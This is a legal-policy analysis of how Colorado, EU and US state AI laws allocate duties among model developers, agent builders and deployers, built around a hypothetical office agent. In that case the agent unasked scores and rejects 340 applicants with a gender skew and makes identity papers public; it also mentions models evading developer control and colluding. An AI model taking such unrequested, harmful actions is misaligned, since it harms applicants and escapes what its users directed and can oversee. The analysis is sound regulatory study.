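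The table shows how the result depends on the way the firm acquired the agent, assuming the model developer sold its model for no particular use.

| How the firm got the agent | Who owes developer documents | Who owes notices, explanations and review | Who can be liable for discrimination under section 1707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought as a hiring tool | Agent builder | Staffing firm | Agent builder and staffing firm, according to fault |
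| Bought as a general office assistant | Nobody | Staffing firm | Staffing firm |
| Built in-house for its own use | Nobody | Staffing firm | Staffing firm |

In all three cases the agent could behave identically and do the same harm to the same people.

The act does not cover harm B, the public folder, because making files public is not a decision about anyone's access to a job. Privacy and data-security laws may apply, and the act leaves them intact. Colorado wrote a law about automated decisions, so the omission of harm B is hardly a drafting error. But the agent builder therefore has no duty under the act for either harm, including the one it could have prevented with a safer default.

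### California, Texas and Connecticut

Other states divide these duties differently. California's new privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, place their main duties on the business that uses the technology, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. That business must give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions for hiring, offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. The rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. They could cover the assistant's unsupervised rejections if the staffing firm met those thresholds, whereas Colorado has no minimum size. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids both developing and deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent.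 Harm A would probably fall outside this prohibition, because neither the companies nor the manager meant to disadvantage women. In Connecticut, one of the duties that began in October 2026 falls only on employers. Mills reports that they must disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they give the advance notice that federal law requires. That duty would not help the 340 applicants, because it covers only people who are losing jobs.

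## The EU's rule that duties follow the intended purpose

The EU AI Act starts from a system's *intended purpose*, as the seller describes it, whereas Colorado bases a deployer's duties on what the deployer does with the product. If the intended purpose includes a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the system is high-risk, and both its provider and its deployer have extensive duties. Otherwise, neither has those duties unless somebody later changes the purpose.

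The EU's duties are also heavier than Colorado's, because a provider must find out before the sale whether its product is fit for its purpose.

### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. It separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that the provider could have expected.

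A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product needing an independent check under other EU laws, such as a medical device, or that is a safety component of such a product. Article 6(2) covers the particular uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The entry on recruitment covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

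The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give a long set of worked examples to help providers do this. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. A tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because the ranking only has to influence that decision appreciably.

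Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed purpose, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a later assessment. The European Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews and software that acknowledges applications by email. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or performance at work. The draft's examples of profiling include a background-check tool that flags unexplained gaps in employment, which is close to what the office assistant did in harm A.

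An AI office assistant can schedule an interview and score an applicant within the same minute. The draft guidelines therefore treat linked components as one system, and they extend this to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A builder could not avoid the rules by dividing a hiring agent into separate modules for reading applications, scoring them and sending letters. But the principle covers only actions that serve an intended purpose, so it does not settle what happens when an agent starts scoring people unasked.

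### What providers and deployers must do

Articles 9 to 17 contain most of the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life, including risks from foreseeable misuse (Article 9)
- use training and test data that meet quality standards, and examine the data for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12)
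- give deployers instructions that explain the system's limitations (Article 13)
- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14)
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)
- assess the system's conformity before sale, register it, correct faults and run a quality-management system (Articles 16 and 17).

The provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector. Even so, a provider that never tests its system for bias breaks the EU rules, though not Colorado's.

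Article 26 gives the deployer of a high-risk system a shorter list of duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and make sure any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend use and warn the provider if it finds a serious risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. When the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is being used.

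This is close to the division that the economic argument recommends, since the provider takes precautions in the design and the deployer takes precautions in the use. But both lists of duties apply only if the system is classified as high-risk. The provider of any other system has no duty under Article 9 to consider foreseeable misuse, even misuse as obvious as an employer asking an office assistant to sort job applications.

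### The postponed dates

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

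Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. This works well enough for a machine that leaves the factory in its final form, but an agent builder may replace the underlying AI model several times a year, and the regulation does not specify whether a new one counts as a significant design change. It probably does if the agent's behaviour changes noticeably. We assume that the builder in the recruitment case first released its assistant in January 2028.

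### Agents sold for everything

If the provider's description determines the intended purpose, a provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes the excluded uses through its examples or product positioning. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

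The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar". It points out that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Those providers have little ground to object to paragraph 12, but it is more controversial for a provider that has neither promoted recruitment nor excluded it.

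The Commission has arguably gone too far. The Act refers to the use that the provider *specifies*, and a provider that says nothing about recruitment does not obviously specify it. Paragraph 12 also relies on what is reasonably foreseeable, although the Act has a separate category for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. The 2026 amendment strengthens this objection. In it, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems intended to produce intimate images without consent and, separately, systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and which lack adequate safeguards. If intended purpose already included foreseeable uses, the second category would have been largely unnecessary.

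However, a claim that an assistant can handle any office task literally includes hiring. It would be strange if a provider that wrote "any office task" had fewer duties than one that listed each task. This defence of paragraph 12 is convincing for products sold as able to do anything, but weaker for a product advertised for a few named functions that don't include hiring.

Paragraph 12 would probably lead to more exclusions and not much more testing. A builder covered by it would have to show that its assistant was suitable for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and many other listed uses. Hardly any builder of an office assistant would attempt that when it could rewrite its brochures and contracts to exclude those uses. The exclusion would do some good if the builder also made the assistant refuse to score applicants, but paragraph 12 only requires the builder to describe the limits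 consistently, not to enforce them in the software.

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). By early December the Commission had apparently published neither a final version nor the separate guidelines on Article 25 promised in the draft. Even final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

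### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to another company in three situations. The staffing firm from the recruitment case could find itself in any of them:

- *It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.* For example, it resells a hiring tool to its clients under its own brand. The firm and the original provider may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
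- *It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.* For example, it retrains the hiring tool on its own past placements, in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the tool's compliance.
- *It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.* For example, it decides to use a general office assistant to screen applicants.

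Of the ways a deployer can become a provider, changing the system's purpose matters most for general-purpose agents, and the Act expressly applies this rule to general-purpose AI systems. The firm can change the purpose without altering the software. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely count as changing its purpose and make the deployer the provider.

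This has some logic, because a company that decides to use an office assistant for hiring is the first in the chain to know about that use and can still decide against it. The Act also avoids Colorado's gap for agents built in-house for hiring, because a company that puts its own system into service for its own use counts as a provider.

The wording is still awkward because it is circular. Intended purpose means the *provider's* intention, and a deployer is not a provider until it has changed the purpose. Lawyers can resolve this by treating the deployer's intention as decisive from the moment of the change. But a deployer seldom writes sales material or technical documentation about its own use, so a court would have to infer its intention from its instructions to the agent, its settings and its working habits.

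### What the original provider must hand over

When a company becomes the provider of a system it did not make, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. The company needs information about the system, so Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new provider.

The 2026 amendment made the cooperation duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted technical access for testing. The amendment also added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the offences that can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

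The duty has one large exception, which applies if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system must not become a high-risk one. The 2024 text already contained this opt-out, and the amendment confirms that it covers cooperation as well as documents.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Companies that make tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2).

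Agents do not fit Article 25(4) easily. Schnurr describes an agent that calls outside services, such as a search engine, at runtime. The agent's provider can hardly negotiate a contract with each service beforehand, and a service may never learn that it has become part of a high-risk system. Being free to use does not exempt many of these services, because they are not released under open-source licences. Schnurr recommends that each company obtain information from its direct suppliers, who would in turn ask their own. He would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system.

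That limit would keep rules for high-risk systems from spreading to much of the internet. It would also benefit large suppliers. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. The new fines may threaten tool suppliers less than they seem to, because they apply to "providers and operators", and a company that only supplies a tool may be neither.

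### Duties without documents

Together, these rules seem to let a builder shift responsibility to its customer. Suppose the agent builder states clearly and consistently that nobody may use its assistant for recruitment or turn it into a high-risk system. The assistant is then not high-risk, so Articles 9 to 17 do not apply to the builder. A customer that uses it for recruitment anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all those duties. Because the builder prohibited this use, it does not have to give the customer the documents needed to meet them.

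The staffing firm could do a fair amount by itself. It could run the assistant on old applications, compare the scores of men and women, and train staff to check the results. But it could not reconstruct how the developer chose the model's training data, redesign the logs, or stop the builder from replacing the model. Without the builder's help, the firm's technical documentation would have large gaps. The model developer has a separate duty to produce documentation, which may fill some of these gaps but will not cover the builder's instructions and tools.

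Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines makes the problem worse. It keeps a broadly marketed agent out of the high-risk category only if the provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses. That provider has very probably also opted out of cooperation, since one clause can easily do both. The cooperation duty would therefore hardly ever arise for general-purpose agents, because either the agent would be high-risk from the beginning, with no change of purpose to trigger the duty, or the provider would have opted out. The duty would mostly help buyers of narrower products, such as a transcription program whose provider saw no need to exclude anything.

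Article 25(4) might still require the builder to give the customer information. The customer is now the provider of a high-risk system, the builder supplied it with an AI system, and Article 25(4) has no opt-out for suppliers. The builder has two good replies. The first is that it supplied the whole system, not something for use inside one. The second is that the opt-out in Article 25(2) would be nearly worthless if Article 25(4) required the builder to provide much the same information anyway. Schnurr would generally let suppliers exclude high-risk uses under Article 25(4) too, by saying so clearly in their terms. A disclaimer would not protect a supplier already in a contract about a high-risk system if the supplier's marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew of that use and had accepted it.

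When a builder opts out, none of Article 25(2) applies, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. Under a literal reading, the builder would therefore remain a provider of the system after its customer has turned it into a high-risk one. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would penalise the builder for using an exclusion that the Act offers.

The argument is therefore largely right about Article 25(2), and Article 25(4) is an uncertain remedy. Whether the result is unfair depends on the customer. A firm that ignores a clear ban on using the assistant for recruitment could have bought a proper hiring tool, whose provider would have had to document it, and denying the firm the documents may even persuade it to do so. But this defence assumes that somebody at the firm decided to use the assistant for recruitment.

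### Who changed the purpose?

In the recruitment case, nobody at the staffing firm decided to have applicants ranked. The assistant chose that step itself.

Whether the Act covers such behaviour has been disputed. It defines an AI system as one that generates "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission has since said that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents" (quoted in *Agents and the EU Act*, by the security company Netskope). This seems right, because the words "such as" leave the list of outputs open, and an agent acts by producing an output, namely a request to a tool.

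This establishes that the Act applies to the assistant, but not whose intention counts when the assistant chooses a high-risk step by itself. There are at least three defensible answers to that question.

**The builder's purpose included recruitment from the start.** The builder advertised the assistant for correspondence, scheduling and paperwork in any business and excluded no uses. Job applications arrive in business mailboxes, and the assistant was plainly able to score them. Under paragraph 12, the authorities could treat it as high-risk from the day of its release, without anyone having changed its purpose. The builder should then have tested it for bias in hiring. The builder would reply that it named three functions, that evaluating people is not one of them, and that non-binding guidelines cannot add a fourth.

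**The staffing firm changed the purpose.** The firm connected the agent to the mailbox and set a goal that involved choosing between people. If a human assistant had ranked the applicants, nobody would doubt that the firm had used ranking to hire. On this view, a company that benefits from its agent's work is also responsible for the means the agent selects. But a provider must assess a high-risk system *before* putting it into service. The firm would have become a provider that evening, already in breach of duties it had had no chance to carry out.

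**Nobody changed the purpose.** Changing a purpose arguably requires a decision by a person or a company, and an agent is neither. The Act's preamble supports this reading by noting that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The new ban on intimate images also supports it, because the ban applies to deployers only if they use a system *for the purpose* of producing such images, not if the system produces them by accident. If nobody changed the purpose, the ranking was at most a foreseeable misuse of a system that was not high-risk, so neither the builder nor the firm had any high-risk duties. The 340 rejected applicants would then have to rely on other laws, such as equality and data protection law.

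A court that wanted to avoid this gap without demanding the impossible might look at what the firm did next. Once somebody at the firm has read the log and seen the scores, continuing to use the assistant for vacancies is a decision, and the firm could fairly be called the provider from then on. This is a sensible compromise for later applicants, but it does nothing for the first 340 and might tempt firms not to read the log.

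The table shows how the result depends on the product and on the answer to this question.

| How the firm got the agent | Who has the high-risk provider's duties | Must the builder give the firm documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought as a hiring tool | Agent builder | Yes, as instructions for use |
| Bought as an office assistant, recruitment not mentioned, and paragraph 12 applies | Agent builder | Yes, as instructions for use |
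| The same, but paragraph 12 does not apply and the firm changed the purpose | Staffing firm | Yes, under Article 25(2) |
| Bought as an office assistant, recruitment clearly excluded, and the firm changed the purpose | Staffing firm | Not under Article 25(2); disputed under Article 25(4) |
| Bought as an office assistant, not high-risk when sold, and nobody changed the purpose | Nobody | No |
| Built in-house for hiring | Staffing firm | There is no outside builder, but suppliers must agree terms under Article 25(4) |

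Silence about recruitment is the worst choice for the builder. The builder risks having the provider's duties under paragraph 12, and even if that paragraph does not apply, it must cooperate with a customer that has changed the purpose. A short, consistent exclusion of recruitment would remove both burdens without changing the software. In Colorado, the same builder can just leave hiring unmentioned.

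The firm has fewer duties if the builder is the provider. It would still have to follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the assistant, and tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system. But the builder would have been responsible for finding the skewed scores before the sale.

Different authorities would probably investigate different parts of the case. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, generally supervises an agent if one corporate group made both the agent and its model. Here the builder bought the model from another company, so a national authority would supervise the builder and the staffing firm, while the AI Office would supervise the model developer. If the skewed scores came partly from the model and partly from the builder's instructions, neither authority would supervise both sources of the problem.

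Harm B, the public folder, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the high-risk rules can still cover it indirectly. If the assistant is high-risk because of recruitment, its provider must manage the risks to applicants' rights, including privacy, and meet the cybersecurity requirements. A provider that did this properly would have noticed that the assistant could publish identity papers without asking. If the assistant is not high-risk, these rules don't require anyone to check for this.

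## Duties placed on the model whatever its use

Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules both depend on what somebody uses an agent for, or says it is for. Other laws place duties on the company that trained the underlying model, whatever its customers do with it. Whether these duties apply depends mainly on how much computing power the company used in training. The company knows that figure before it sells anything, so these laws do not rely on premise 1, that the parties can know the relevant uses in advance.

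EU duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, whatever the model's use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply only to the most powerful models. Congress has passed no comparable law, though several bills are pending.

### What every model developer owes in the EU

The usual measure of training is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards. The definition can still exclude a larger model that does only a narrow kind of task, or include a smaller one that is versatile.

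Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of any such model to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
- give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

The second duty matters most for agents. The developer must tell agent builders, without waiting for a request, what tasks the model is intended for and which uses it permits. It must also explain how to integrate the model, and describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data.

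Unlike in Colorado, the developer must provide these documents however it markets the model. An employer that builds its own hiring agent is also entitled to them. A staffing firm that subscribes to a finished assistant does not integrate the model into a system, so the model developer does not have to give it the documents, at least until the firm becomes the system's provider.

The Act requires the documents to give builders a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but they may still contain little detail. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer could report good results across many tasks and add only general caveats. A builder that wants details about its own kind of product has few ways under the Act to demand them.

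Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. According to Teichmann, these developers are treated more lightly because a company that releases its model to everyone can no longer control what they do with it. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

### Models with systemic risk

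Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

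The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to its guidance on agents, the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model could therefore be subject to the extra duties because it would work well as an agent, even if nobody has built one with it yet.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Colorado does not require developers to search for faults in this way.

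Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce both articles. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, its powers include evaluating models itself, requiring developers to reduce risks, and imposing fines, again of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

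### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains at some length how to assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. Developers may follow the Code or show that they comply with Article 55 in another way, as Meta must after refusing to sign the Code.

The Code requires developers to consider four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks that arise from what the model can do.

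The developer must test the model with tools and with "scaffolding", the software that runs an agent's loop, as well as with single questions. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the model a long job, such as handling customer requests, and watch whether it begins to take unintended actions as conditions change. The Code's list of things to consider includes learning after release and collusion with other AI systems. If the risk is unacceptable once a margin for error is included, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back.

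The Code is a serious attempt to make model developers think about agents. But many of the safeguards it recommends, such as blocking certain requests, work better against a single harmful instruction than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy through steps that each look harmless.

The extent of a developer's duties is also unclear. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, ask what the risk assessment must include when it covers the "foreseeable" integration of a model into agents. They note that the Code recognises risks from agents interacting with one another but does not settle whether model developers have any responsibility for them. The Code is much more precise about responsibility within a developer's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four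 functions that each developer must assign: oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### When a modifier becomes the model's provider

An agent builder may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the builder's own data. If the change is large enough, the builder becomes the provider of a new model and takes on the duties that go with it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines give fallback thresholds for builders that cannot find out or estimate the original figure.

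For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the builder would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to cross the line. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained from scratch with that much compute. Hardly any builder will use that much, and the European Commission says it wants most fine-tuning to fall below the line. A builder that does cross it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

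The one-third guideline makes sense for models but does not cover most of what turns a model into an agent. A builder that connects a model to a mailbox and lets it publish folders does no training, so it uses none of the computing power the guideline counts, however much it increases the harm the model can do. The builder may still be the provider of an AI *system*, with duties that depend on the system's purpose.

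Teichmann suggests criteria such as how far the modification alters the model's behaviour, or whether it adapts the model to a high-risk use. Behaviour is closer to what the law should address, since a small amount of training can change it a lot. But a builder could not be sure of its status until it had tested the result, whereas it can usually estimate how much computing power it used from the bill.

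### Three state laws on frontier models

California was the first state to act. Its Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that it followed a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to act, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

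The laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company must itself have used that much computing power, so an agent builder that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is not a frontier developer.

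A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it. With each new model it must publish a report that includes the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

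The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
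| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The figure for the California penalty comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. For the smallest company that counts as large, the $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be at least 15 million euros.

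The audit is the most important addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework, but no state limits how much risk a framework may accept. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

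Illinois also lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California and New York allow this only for incident reports. The Illinois option covers more than incident reports, but the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and audits.

### What counts as a catastrophe

All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. It is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

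- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, this leaves out many accidents. Suppose an agent running a water-treatment plant misreads a sensor and poisons 60 people. The number of victims is high enough, but a human operator who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault, and the agent has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. The model developer could therefore argue that its framework did not have to address such an accident.

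The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the agent only requested a valve reading and a faulty tool opened the valve instead, the company that made or chose the tool is mainly at fault. None of the three laws places a duty on that company unless it also trains frontier models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but it does not require other companies to do anything before a harm occurs.

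### The recruitment case under the model rules

Every duty described above will apply by early 2028 if the model developer in the recruitment case is a large frontier developer, does business in all three states, and has a model with systemic risk under the EU Act.

The state laws would make no difference to either harm. In harm A, the skewed rejections, nobody dies or is physically injured, and a lost chance of a job is not property damage. If the same tendency led 100,000 employers to reject 340 people each, 34 million people would lose a chance of work, but the harm would still not legally count as a catastrophe. In harm B, the public folder, criminals might use the identity papers to steal money. Even if each of the 400 applicants lost $10,000, the total would be $4 million, 0.4% of the threshold.

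EU law comes closer to covering harm A. Systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and a flaw in one model can affect every employer that uses it. If training led the model to mark down employment gaps, the developer could perhaps have found this by testing. But under the Code a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a far simpler program can mark people down for a gap. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to test for this. It might have to report harm A as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, but only if it heard about the rejections.

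Harm B depends even more on the builder. The builder's default settings gave the assistant permission to make the folder public, so the assistant did not escape anyone's control. Tests with tools might show that the model shares files too readily, but they would help little if the developer's test software, unlike the builder's, always required confirmation before publishing.

Article 53 at least requires the model developer to give the agent builder some documents. These may describe the training data, but they will not include instructions to change a default that the model developer has never seen.

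### One fix for every use

Despite these gaps, there is a strong case for putting some duties on the model. A safeguard in the model reaches every product built on it, which is why the benefit of the developer's safeguard easily exceeded its cost in the worked example.

Duties on the model also help when the deployer is malicious. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a group probably backed by the Chinese state used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage. Requiring those deployers to supervise their agents properly would have been pointless. The model developer has far more influence over them, because it decides when to release a capability and who may use it. The four risks named in the Code and the catastrophes listed in the state laws mostly involve malicious deployers, so legislators were right to place the duty for them on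 the model developer.

Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, as the California legislature admits. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and it told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify this. A computing-power threshold does better on both counts than a test that depends on how a seller describes its product.

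### Settings the developer never sees

The main objection is that a developer cannot assess a setting it knows nothing about. An experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues illustrates the problem. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, where it lost money. Results improved substantially months later, when the company tried again with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system was then tried at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

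Anthropic had built the whole agent and had already seen an earlier version go wrong, yet the agent's success in Anthropic's own offices did not predict what would happen at the newspaper. A developer that supplies only the model knows much less about where it will be used. A newspaper is not a typical workplace, though, and we can't tell from one failure there how often agents fail elsewhere.

However, the objection does not justify every gap in the model rules. A developer could train its model to ask before making private files public, without knowing anything about the customer's business. It could also test for bias in hiring. The state laws require neither step because they address catastrophes, but a legislature could extend them to lesser harms. That change would still not let the developer inspect the builder's instructions or the old files on the staffing firm's drive, either of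 which could have caused the skewed rejections.

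## What developers and deployers cannot see

A model developer cannot look inside the staffing firm's drive, and the firm cannot look inside the model, but both could still do their duty if each told the other what it needed to know. Premise 2 of the case for dividing duties assumes that each party knows what its duties require, or that someone can tell it.

How well a legal duty to disclose works depends on why a fact is missing. It works well when the company that made a model or an agent knows of a fault and keeps quiet about it. It does less when the facts are scattered among thousands of customers, who may know things the makers have no way of seeing, such as which tools they have connected and whose data the agent reads. It cannot help when nobody has run a particular model with particular tools on a particular task, because nobody has the facts to disclose.

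### What the makers know and do not publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never reaches outsiders. Two surveys have measured how much companies publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses particular facts about its main model or its practices. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the list of companies had changed, so the two averages are not really comparable. Still, some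 of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power it had used in training.

An agent builder would care more about the detailed results than the average score. Companies scored only 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. At least six had no public system for numbering and retiring versions, so a builder can't easily tell whether last month's test results still apply to the model it uses today.

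Agents are no better documented than models. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of thirty agents. Eight of these facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and they found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, where 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four of the thirty agents had their own system card, a published report on the safety of that particular product, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

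Both surveys cover only public information. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, and an empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The model survey describes products that were current in May 2025, before EU law required developers to give agent builders any documents.

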